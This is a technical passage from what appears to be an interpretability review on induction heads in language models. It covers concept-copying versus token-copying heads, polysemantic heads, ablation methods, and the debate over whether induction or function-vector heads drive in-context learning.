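The repeated random-token test is designed to find heads that can copy anything, so it isn't suited to finding heads that copy only meaningful text. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy a word or name as a unit, even when the tokenizer has split it into several tokens.

The tokenizer splits "waxwing", for instance, into "w", "ax" and "wing". An ordinary induction head would copy these tokens one at a time. A head that copies the whole word could pass on information about "ax" before the model has reached "w".

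To measure this, Feucht and colleagues used the same procedure as for the token-copying score, but put a name or phrase in place of the random continuation. They took 1,024 of these from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. Suppose the first half of the prompt ends with "bar" followed by "waxwing", and the second half ends with "bar" followed by "w". The model should now predict "ax". They put a head's saved output back at the second "bar", one token before "w", and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. If $c_2$ is the second token of each name or phrase and $C$ is the whole set, the concept-copying score is

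$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big(P_h(c_2) - P_0(c_2)\big)$$

A head could also score well by carrying the next two tokens, whatever they were. To test this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second token of random continuations. In all four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B), the largest effect was at most a third as large as for names and phrases. This suggests that the heads carry something specific to meaningful text, although it may be less than the full word. Once the model has read the "w" in "waxwing", a hint as vague as "a kind of bird" could help it predict "ax".

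The heads with the highest concept-copying scores were mostly different from those with the highest token-copying scores, and the two scores weren't correlated. Concept-copying heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token-copying heads were more scattered and more likely to be in late layers.

The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. In one example, Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which consists of the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". Its leading token-copying heads attend to "window", the token that comes next. Its leading concept-copying heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word, where earlier research suggests that models gather information about the whole word. Across all heads in the model, the concept-copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the name or phrase.

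The standard test misses these heads because the prefix-matching score counts only attention to the next token, so attending to "ane" doesn't raise the score. Random sequences also contain real words only by accident.

Token-copying and concept-copying heads overlap somewhat. Head 11.2, one of the leading token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B, also attends strongly to the ends of words. Some concept-copying heads also attend to the next random token, with value-weighted prefix-matching scores of up to 0.20. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept-copying heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so concept-copying heads may develop from token-copying ones. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

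Feucht and colleagues tested what each group of heads does by replacing their outputs with averages. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. A further task used random tokens instead of words. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Task | Without the top concept-copying heads | Without the top token-copying heads |
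|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Exact copies of English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Exact copies of random tokens | Little effect | Copying fails |

The model could still copy English words after either group of heads was removed, presumably because it can copy them either by meaning or token by token. Random tokens have no meaning, so the model needs its token-copying heads to copy them. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but removing the token-copying heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9B. The separation between the two groups was also weaker for single-token words, where token-copying heads may help with meaning too.

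Feucht and colleagues compare the two groups of heads to two routes people use to read. One route converts letters to sounds, and the other goes straight to the word's meaning. Some patients with brain injuries lose the first route but keep the second, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot".

When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads (about 3% of the total) from Llama-2-7B and asked it to repeat a sentence exactly, the model paraphrased it instead. It dropped a short aside, changed a preposition and reordered the ending, but kept most of the meaning. With 32 heads removed, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way of building the same list.

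These are individual examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because that number showed the effect without stopping the models from copying altogether. But the examples fit the results from the word lists, and they show how the standard test could mislead researchers. If a researcher removed the heads with the highest scores on random tokens and found that translation still worked, it would be wrong to conclude that translation doesn't depend on copying from the prompt, because the heads that do that copying may not have been among those removed.

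### Other heads that the tests may miss

The test can miss induction heads that attend only to nearby tokens. Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models contain local attention heads, which can attend only to tokens within a fixed distance. Their test repeats a sequence of 25 tokens, so the nearest target is 24 positions back. A head limited to the previous 16 tokens would score 0, even if it reliably continued phrases repeated within that range. The description of the models doesn't include the distance, so it isn't clear whether any heads were affected. Repeating a shorter sequence would avoid the problem.

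Olsson and colleagues also report an unusual head in their six-layer attention-only model. It developed in the second half of training and isn't an induction head by their tests. Yet removing it changed the model's predictions much as undoing the changes that occurred when induction heads formed would. They didn't find out what this head does. It may support induction without performing it, or contribute to another use of context that the tests don't measure.

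In a comment on an online forum, a researcher described other heads in GPT-2 small that the tests may have missed. The researcher replaced the distant context in a head's input with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model became at using its context. Some heads were sensitive to distant context but had low induction scores. The comment doesn't give numbers or identify the heads, so it is weak evidence. The researcher also didn't know whether the heads were doing some form of induction on natural text or something else. Their low scores on the random-token test are a mistake only if they were doing induction.

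### Controls that separate the cases

Each of these heads differs from an ordinary induction head on at least one further test:

| Control | An ordinary induction head | The head it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the length of the copies | Keeps a high score | A fixed-distance head drops to a low score |
| Replace the first copy with unrelated tokens | Stops attending to the old target position | A fixed-distance head keeps attending there |
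| Measure the direct-logit score on repeated tokens | Raises the correct token | A suppressing head lowers it |
| Remove earlier induction heads and score again | Keeps most of its score | A head that relies on their match loses much of its score |
| Use sentences where induction predicts the wrong answer | Attends to the token that induction predicts | A name mover attends to a name |
| Measure the concept-copying score | Has little effect on the second token of a word | A concept-copying head raises it |

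The first three controls take little enough compute to run on every head. Varying the length only requires changing the random sequences, and the direct-logit score can use the same runs as the prefix-matching score. Feucht and colleagues' procedure already includes the second control, since it replaces the first half of the prompt with unrelated tokens.

Removing earlier heads takes more care, because an ordinary induction head needs a previous-token head and would also score lower without it. The control should remove only earlier heads that attend to the induction target. Even then, a score that stays high isn't conclusive, because other heads can take over the matching. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy names mainly when the usual name movers are missing, and induction heads may have similar backups. Checking the attention of the remaining heads after each removal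 would show whether this had happened.

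## Heads that do several jobs

Researchers call an attention head polysemantic if it does different jobs on different inputs. The repeated random-token test uses only one kind of input, so a head with a high score may still do something else on ordinary text. Three situations are easy to confuse:

- **One general operation.** The head follows a single rule whose results look different on different inputs. A head that copies whatever came after something similar would repeat a phrase in one text and help translate a sentence in another.
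- **Several unrelated operations.** The head's weights contain separate rules, and the input determines which of them takes effect.
- **One operation spread over several heads.** Each head does part of a job, so none of them makes sense when studied alone.

A head is polysemantic in the strict sense only if it performs several unrelated operations. The name "induction head" describes only one of those operations. The name is also too narrow for a head that performs a single operation more general than induction. If induction is spread over several heads, each may score too low to be called an induction head.

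A single head can do several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues contrast heads with the neurons in MLP layers. A neuron writes along one direction in the residual stream, so later layers can't distinguish between two of its jobs from its output alone. A head whose value vector has 64 entries can write along as many as 64 independent directions, so later layers can read the results of different jobs separately.

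### Three induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues picked three heads from their largest model that pass both tests on random tokens, and looked at what each does on other text.

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score (activation) | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

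The paper places the last head in layer 8 in its table of scores but in layer 26 in its text.

The literal copying head helps predict repeats of "Dursley" and "a small son" in the opening of Harry Potter, and then whole sentences when the passage starts again.

For the translation head, the input was a sentence about the largest temple the speaker had ever seen, given in English, then French, then German. As the model reads a later version, the head attends to the word in the earlier versions that comes next in meaning. After the German "größte" ("largest"), for example, it would attend to "temple". The three languages order their words differently, so the head cannot always move through the earlier versions in order.

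Even when this head attends to the matching word, it doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers need to process the head's output further. This would also fit the head's low copying score, which leaves out what a head contributes through later layers.

The pattern-matching head had a harder task. Each line of the input contained two words and a label, and the label depended on the kinds of word:

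| | Animal | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| **Month** | 0 | 1 |
| **Colour** | 2 | 3 |

To predict the label after the colon in a line such as "July lion: 0" or "blue cherry: 3", the head should attend to an earlier line of the same type. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to correct positions.

The head's attention is far from perfect, but literal matching would do worse, so the head seems to use the categories of the words. Every line has a colon, so a head that matched only the colon would spread its attention over all the earlier labels, only about a quarter of which would be correct. A head that matched "lion:" would find earlier lines about lions, but about half of those would begin with a colour instead of a month.

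These are hand-picked examples from a model with 1,600 heads. They show that a head can pass the random-token tests and also do something more abstract, but not how common this is among high-scoring heads.

### Two explanations for the overlap

Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the same heads might do both. The first is that the heads follow a general rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. Literal copying is the special case in which A\* is identical to A and B\* to B, and the researchers point out that translating English into English is the same as copying it.

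The second is that a head's behaviour depends on where its input comes from. A head might copy literally when its input comes from the tokens themselves, and match more abstractly when it comes from earlier layers. For instance, if those layers represent an English word and its French translation in the same way, a head that matches identical representations will match the two words.

A researcher could help separate these explanations by removing the abstract information that earlier layers add and leaving the information about individual tokens. If the head uses different inputs for its two behaviours, it should stop translating but still copy random tokens. If it always matches on the abstract representation, it should get worse at both.

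The uncertainty about the pattern-matching head's layer matters because a head in layer 26 has 25 earlier layers that could detect that a line contains a month and an animal, while a head in layer 8 has only seven.

### The fallback argument

A more sceptical reading is that induction isn't the main job of some of these heads, and that they do it on random tokens only because nothing else is possible. The argument has four steps:

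1. Repeated random tokens have no grammar, meaning or topic. The earlier copy is the only useful guide to the next token.
2. Ordinary text offers many other cues, and training may have shaped a head to use a complicated mixture of them.
3. On random tokens, those other cues are missing. If the head responds to repetition at all, repetition may now determine where it attends.
4. A high score is therefore compatible with induction being only a small part of what the head does on ordinary text.

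The softmax function can easily produce this behavior. Suppose a head adds 10 to the attention score of a token that fits by meaning and 8 to the score of a literal match, while a hundred other tokens stay at 0. On random tokens, no token fits by meaning, so the literal match gets 97% of the attention and the prefix-matching score would be close to 1. On text that offers both, the token that fits by meaning gets 88% and the literal match gets 12%.

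Luger and colleagues note that a head can implement this kind of priority simply by giving one set of tokens higher scores than another, but say they don't know how often heads do this. Their method breaks down the attention between one pair of tokens at a time, so it would miss the competition between tokens.

The first step is true by construction, and the translation and pattern-matching heads support the second. The third applies only to heads that have some way of matching tokens to fall back on. Most heads score low on the test, so they probably lack a method that works well on this input. A high score is therefore good evidence that a head can do induction, but much weaker evidence of how often it does so on ordinary text.

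### What would settle the question

The most direct test of the fallback argument uses ordinary text in which a literal match and another cue point to different tokens. A head that mainly does induction should follow the literal match, while one that only falls back on induction should follow the other cue. The name movers in the previous section, which attend to a name when literal induction would pick "the", behave like the second kind.

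Such examples still cover only the cases a researcher thinks to look for. A broader test is to propose a rule and measure how much of the head's effect it explains across the model's whole training distribution. *Copy Suppression* did this for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers from the previous section. The proposed rule was that the head suppresses copying of any token, not just names, and it explained 76.9% of the head's impact. Earlier studies had seen the head behave oddly on narrow tasks, but it turned out to have one main role. Olsson and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for their three heads.

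If one rule explains a head's effect, that is good evidence that the head performs a single operation, but a researcher who finds two behaviours also needs to know whether they are separate. Luger and colleagues propose splitting the head by finding weights for several smaller attention heads, each doing one job, and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output. They describe this as a goal for future work. A clean split would support the view that the head performs several unrelated operations, but a failed split would be harder to interpret because the splitting method might be at fault.

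### The remainder in two-layer models

Adam Scherlis's experiment at Redwood Research, described in the first section, is a small version of the test across ordinary text. If $L$ is the model's loss (its average prediction error), the share of a head's contribution that an idealised attention pattern recovers is

$$\frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

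Suppose deleting the induction head raises the loss by 0.20. Exact one-token matching recovered about 65% of the loss increase, so it would leave an increase of 0.07. Adding two-token matches would reduce that to 0.05. The method recovered almost all of the increase for the previous-token head, so the shortfall for the induction head isn't a general fault of the method.

The experiment doesn't show what accounts for the missing quarter. It could be a second job, matches longer than two tokens, or matches between similar tokens. In his comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper, Scherlis reports that the head's OV circuit, which handles copying, does some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings, which hints at the last possibility. Literal and fuzzy induction therefore aren't sharply distinct, even in a two-layer model without MLPs.

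### Inspecting every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to describe all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In most layers, the autoencoder used 20 or fewer features on average.

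They trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads, joined end to end. Each feature direction therefore has 12 slices, one for each head. If $\mathbf{d}_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If one head's slice has length 0.9 and the other 11 have length 0.01 each, the first head's share is 0.9/1.01, or 89%.

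For each head, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the largest shares. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. The other 130, or about 90%, had features that seemed unrelated, which the researchers took as evidence that each of those heads does at least two different tasks.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ten features may not include a head's rarer jobs, so some of the 14 heads may be polysemantic after all. A head with only one job may also be counted as polysemantic, because a general operation can appear as many separate features. The autoencoders found hundreds of induction features, each for a single token, such as one for predicting "board" by induction. An inspector can easily see that these belong together, but may find it much harder to group the features of an unfamiliar operation. Luger and colleagues similarly worry that methods of this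 kind split copying into many features when it might be better understood as one behaviour.

The autoencoder features of head 10.2 suggested that it does two jobs: copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing web addresses with plausible strings of characters. To check this without the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues built a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads in that layer one at a time. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 damaged the model's predictions more than removing any of the other 11.

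Literal induction would predict the digit example, since "8" came after "/" the first time. It wouldn't predict the completion of an unfamiliar web address, because there may be no earlier copy. If head 10.2 also does well on repeated random tokens, the label "induction head" would describe only part of what it does. The check shows that the head matters for both tasks, but doesn't prove that it uses separate mechanisms for them.

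### Short and long prefixes

The same method revealed a difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 small, which are in the same layer, both do induction, and had seemed redundant. The top features of head 5.1 mostly responded when at least two tokens matched the earlier text.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed this with random tokens, varying the length of the match. With a one-token match, head 5.1 had an induction score (their name for the prefix-matching score) below 0.3. With longer matches, its score rose above 0.7. Head 5.5 scored about 0.7 even with a one-token match.

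They also took real examples of long matches from the training text and replaced one earlier token, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The two heads therefore behave differently on the short matches that are common in prose.

The standard test hides this difference because almost all of its matches are longer than one token. Suppose head 5.1 gave its target 0.3 of its attention at the first position in the second copy and 0.7 at each of the other 49. Its score would be

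$$\frac{0.3 + 49 \times 0.7}{50} \approx 0.69,$$

compared with 0.70 for a head that ignored the length of the match. Scoring that first position separately, over many sequences, would distinguish the two.

Heads in a larger model also seem to normally respond more strongly to longer matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* identified 107 heads in Mistral-7B that responded clearly to one-token matches in novels. When more tokens matched, 101 of them responded at least 1.5 times as strongly, five responded about equally and one responded less strongly. This is a difference of degree and not a second job, since a head can use the same rule and give longer matches more weight.

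### Evidence from larger models

Luger and colleagues found clear examples of both a polysemantic head and a general one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The polysemantic head is in an early layer, and previous research had described it as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad range of text, it did three things:

- From a line break, it attended to an earlier line break, which helps to measure the line.
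- From a later part of a word, it attended to an earlier part, such as from "ability" to "interpret".
- From the end of a year, it attended to the start. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from "776" to "1".

To check that the head's three behaviours were distinct, the researchers examined its queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which these vectors varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in every case. The researchers regard this as only a hint, since vectors can look separate without the difference affecting what the head does, but they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

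Even then, they hadn't fully described its jobs. When they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither their examples nor their breakdown into features had revealed.

The second head had been identified by its role in multiple-choice questions, where it picks out the correct answer, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also helped the model name the sentiment of a text and keep track of the speakers in a dialogue. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

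In all the examples analyzed, the OV circuit copied what was stored at the attended token. The QK circuit matched a signal that relevant content was about to come up to content that the model had marked as relevant. Features for different kinds of relevant content were almost orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a feature about years were all about years.

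Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head does one general job. They aren't sure, because they studied only a handful of examples and couldn't describe the job precisely enough to test the description on other examples.

The head from the first section that matches lines of verse by sound is closer to what Olsson and colleagues described, because it also matches literally. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". After "I'm" has appeared once, it also attends from a later "'m" to the token that followed the first "'m". In both cases it attends to what came after a match, which supports the idea that this head, at least, follows a general rule. This doesn't show that the translation head in the older model works the same way.

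Heads are harder to classify in surveys of whole models. In Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorted each head's attention into 12 operations, excluding attention to the start token and other attention sinks. Only one of the 1,024 heads had nearly all of its remaining attention in a single operation, while 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. In the typical head, the largest operation accounted for just 23% of the remaining attention.

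But these operations mostly describe where the attended token is, such as 9 to 16 tokens back. A head that gathers nearby words on the same topic would count as doing several operations even if it had only one job. When the paper merged the 12 operations into four families, 191 heads put nearly all their attention on nearby tokens. The survey therefore shows that attention is usually spread out, which doesn't establish that most heads are polysemantic.

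*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) raised a head's attention between chosen pairs of tokens to see whether translation improved. In EuroLLM, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, some heads helped with several relations between tokens, and even in different languages. The paper suggests that these heads write something useful for all of these tasks, which would make them general rather than polysemantic. Forcing a head to attend to a token shows what the head could contribute, but it may rarely attend there on its own.

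*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that polysemanticity appears to increase with model size. The counts above can't confirm this because the GPT-2 small estimate is based on features and the Mistral-7B estimate is based on positions. Comparing model sizes would require the same definition and method for each model.

Evidence for one operation spread over several heads is weaker still. Luger and colleagues suspect it happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Several heads often contribute to one task, but that doesn't show that they share a single operation if each head makes sense by itself. If induction were spread out this way, a test that scores heads one at a time could miss it. Ten heads might each give the target a tenth of their attention and score only 0.1, but have a large effect together.

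### A head that changes jobs during training

A head can also do different jobs at different times. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word.

To measure this, they gave the model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, followed by a new question. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer, the function-vector score is

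$$P_{\text{head replaced}} - P_{\text{shuffled prompt}}$$

A high score means that the head's output alone restores some of the information about the task.

Head 8.17 in Pythia 6.9B had a high induction score early in training, which later fell as its function-vector score rose. Many function-vector heads in the seven Pythia models studied had a similar history. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000.

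Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. One is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, and these heads stop performing induction once they learn something more effective. The other is that the heads are polysemantic and still perform both functions, but their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve more purposes.

They argue against the second explanation by pointing out that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still lowers the model's performance on tasks. This shows that the function-vector mechanism can work without much induction in the same head, though some other heads may do both.

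The falling induction score is a better reason to doubt the second explanation. Random tokens don't demonstrate a task, so a second job that was active only on task prompts would leave the score unchanged. For the score to fall, the two jobs would have to interfere, perhaps by competing for the same weights. The general-rule explanation also has trouble explaining head 8.17, because a head that had only broadened its matching should still be able to copy random tokens.

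The change may also be incomplete. At the end of training, function-vector heads in most of the models still ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This suggests that many of these heads keep some of their earlier ability, although a head can rank high without a high score because most heads score low.

Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that turned into induction heads. This is not very surprising, because induction heads form first. A head could make this change only by learning the function-vector mechanism late in training and then replacing it with induction. The study also examined only eight checkpoints per model, so it could have missed a brief change. It did find induction heads that turned into function-vector heads, so a list of induction heads from an early checkpoint may be wrong for the finished model. Researchers should score the version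 they want to study.

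## What removing high-scoring heads shows

A high prefix-matching score doesn't show that the model needs the head, even to repeat random text. Other heads may promote the same token, or later layers may cancel what the head writes. To test whether the model needs the head, researchers ablate (disable) it, run the model again and measure what gets worse.

### Three kinds of ablation

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, which can do damage unrelated to the head's function. If a head adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every input, later MLP layers will have adapted to it during training. Removing that vector may disrupt them even though the head carried no information about the text. Olsson and colleagues note that an ablation might "break" neurons by shifting their effective bias.

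Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average output over many texts. This removes only what varies between inputs, so the result depends on which texts are averaged. For example, when a function-vector head is ablated on prompts that ask for the opposite of a word, an average taken only from such prompts still contains the task information, so the ablation removes very little. Using an average from unrelated text removes that information.

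Pattern-preserving ablation removes a head's output but keeps all the attention patterns as they were in the intact model. Ordinary ablation of a previous-token head also disables the induction heads that depend on it. With the patterns frozen, those induction heads still attend to the right tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure the previous-token head's contribution to prefix matching. Olsson and colleagues point out that in attention-only models, pattern-preserving ablation is the same as subtracting from the logits every term that contains the ablated head. This equivalence fails in models with MLP layers, because those layers are non-linear.

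### Why scoring comes first

Olsson and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as about $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Each run takes compute proportional to $N$, and they assumed that the number of heads grows as $N^{0.33}$. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters would then have about 10 times as many heads and take about 10,000 times as much compute to test.

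The number of heads in Olsson and colleagues' models seems to grow faster with model size than an exponent of 0.33 would predict. The smallest full-scale model had 13 million parameters and 32 heads, and the largest had 13 billion parameters and 1,600 heads. With 1,000 times as many parameters and 50 times as many heads, ablating every head would take about 50,000 times as much compute. The exponent of 0.33 fits the number of layers instead, which rose from 4 to 40. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations, counting repeats at different points in training, but none on the full-scale models.

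Most later studies score every head first and then remove the top few percent together. This takes only a few runs, but it doesn't test the low-scoring heads or show how much each removed head contributed.

### Single heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In their small attention-only models, almost all of this fall came from induction heads. They considered the evidence from small models with MLPs only suggestive, because the effect of removing several heads from those models isn't the sum of the heads' separate effects.

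Removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning, measured as the fall in loss between token 50 and token 500. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a fall of 0.4. If removing a head raises these losses to 3.4 and 2.8, the fall grows to 0.6, although the model now predicts both tokens worse. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so the context can help more when the model's use of general knowledge is damaged. They also found an induction head in a six-layer model whose removal had the opposite of the usual effect on the measure, and couldn't explain why.

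A change in this measure is therefore hard to interpret without the two losses behind it.

### The top 1% and 3% in larger models

Bansal and colleagues instead ranked the heads in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, by their importance for task performance, and found that they could remove about 70% of the heads with little loss. The important heads were much the same across tasks and numbers of examples, and they partly overlapped with the heads that had high prefix-matching scores. Crosbie and Shutova observe that this didn't directly measure what the induction heads contribute.

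Crosbie and Shutova tested that contribution in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score alone and ablated the top 1% and 3% (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B). For mean ablation, they replaced each ablated head's output with its average over 500 samples of 3,000 tokens, built from sentences in a standard language-understanding dataset. As a comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so that damage to a particular layer couldn't explain the difference.

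Some of their tasks used arbitrary labels so that a model's training would help it less. In the repetition task, a repeating sequence such as "X H X H" is labeled "Foo" and a random one such as "Z E W F" is labeled "Bar". In a task with word pairs, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". In the two-label version, they left out examples that shared a word with the question in the same role. If the question was "mango shark", the prompt couldn't include "mango monkey".

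The table gives accuracy in percent, with ten examples in the prompt for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-label one.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
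| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads left its accuracy on the repetition task near the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The same ablation affected InternLM2-20B's accuracy much less on the two-label tasks, but about as much on the four-label task.

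Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven ordinary classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is subjective. For these, they measured the benefit of examples as the model's accuracy with ten examples minus its accuracy with none. If examples normally raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, but an ablated model gets 60% without them and 58% with them, the benefit falls from 20 percentage points to −2, a drop of 110%.

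On the subjectivity task, removing the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads cut the benefit of the examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, the benefit fell by 113%, so the examples had become slightly harmful. On hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing the top heads and removing random ones. When the researchers replaced meaningful labels with "Foo" and "Bar", removing the top 1% lowered Llama-3-8B's performance by around 20% on the three tasks it could still do. Removing the top 3% lowered it no further, which suggests that the heads responsible were among the very highest scorers.

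### Blocking only the induction pattern

A high-scoring head may matter for reasons other than induction. To check this, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would use, by setting those attention scores to $-\infty$ before the softmax. In the word-pair tasks, they stopped each token from attending to any token that followed an earlier token of the same category. For example, the final colon couldn't attend to the labels that followed earlier colons, and a fruit couldn't attend to the animals that followed earlier fruits. In the letter tasks, they applied the block only to labels, colons and line breaks.

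In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern usually lowered accuracy about as much as removing the heads. Blocking it in the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 58.7%, compared with 51.5% when those heads were removed. The gap was wider for word pairs with two labels, where accuracy was 82.2% with the pattern blocked and 69.4% with the heads removed, so the heads seem to contribute something besides the pattern on that task.

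In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern usually did more damage than removing the heads. On the repetition task, accuracy was 61.2% with blocking and 72.5% with the same heads removed. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on the pattern. Blocking is probably more harmful because the softmax redistributes the blocked attention among the remaining tokens. A head that copies whatever it attends to may then promote wrong answers, whereas an average output doesn't favor any particular answer.

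This experiment is better evidence for induction than removing whole heads, but it doesn't isolate copying. It also hides the labels from any function-vector head that uses them to identify the task, so it would disrupt that head too.

### Function-vector heads as the comparison

If most heads are as dispensable as Bansal and colleagues found in OPT-66B, removing high-scoring heads can easily do more damage than removing random ones. Yin and Steinhardt used a more demanding comparison in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the heads once by prefix-matching score and once by function-vector score, then removed the top 1% to 20% of each list.

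They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. None of these tasks were among the 26 they had used to find the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two had similar effects. They used mean ablation, and report that the findings held when they instead used zero ablation or replaced each output with that of another randomly chosen head.

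The results up to this point are compatible with those of Crosbie and Shutova, because removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, but they disagree at the next step. The top 2% of heads in the two rankings did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is one to three heads out of 20. But the overlap grows as the lists get longer, so removing the top 20% by prefix matching also removes many function-vector heads.

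Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. They concluded that earlier studies may have credited induction with effects that came from heads with function-vector properties.

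The exclusion rule doesn't separate the two groups completely. Function-vector heads tend to rank high for prefix matching but outside the top 2%, so the rule doesn't exclude them. Some of the damage from removing "pure" function-vector heads could come from losing induction. Weaker function-vector heads may also remain among the "pure" induction heads.

The function-vector score comes from few-shot prompts and the prefix-matching score from random tokens, so we should expect the function-vector score to be better at finding heads that matter for few-shot prompts. Testing on separate tasks prevents the ranking from being fitted to those tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The experiment is strong evidence that prefix matching is a poor way to find the heads that few-shot answers depend on in larger models, but weaker evidence that induction plays no part in producing those answers.

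### What the two measures of in-context learning explain

Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the conflict with earlier work to the use of one name for two measures: few-shot accuracy and the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They call the second measure the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the result for accuracy. The gap narrowed as models got larger. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

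These measures differ because ordinary text contains many repeated phrases. A model can predict the later parts of an article better by copying names and phrases from the earlier parts, without learning any task from examples. But the answer to a few-shot prompt, such as the opposite of a given word, may not appear anywhere in the prompt.

This can explain why Yin and Steinhardt's results conflict with those of Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss measure, but not why they conflict with those of Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured accuracy. The overlap between the two kinds of head and the choice of tasks are better explanations for the second conflict. Crosbie and Shutova used classification, in which the correct label normally appears in the examples, so a model can answer by copying it. Repeating their "Foo" and "Bar" experiments while leaving the function-vector heads intact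 would show how much of the effect depends on the overlap.

### The same test on grown and looped models

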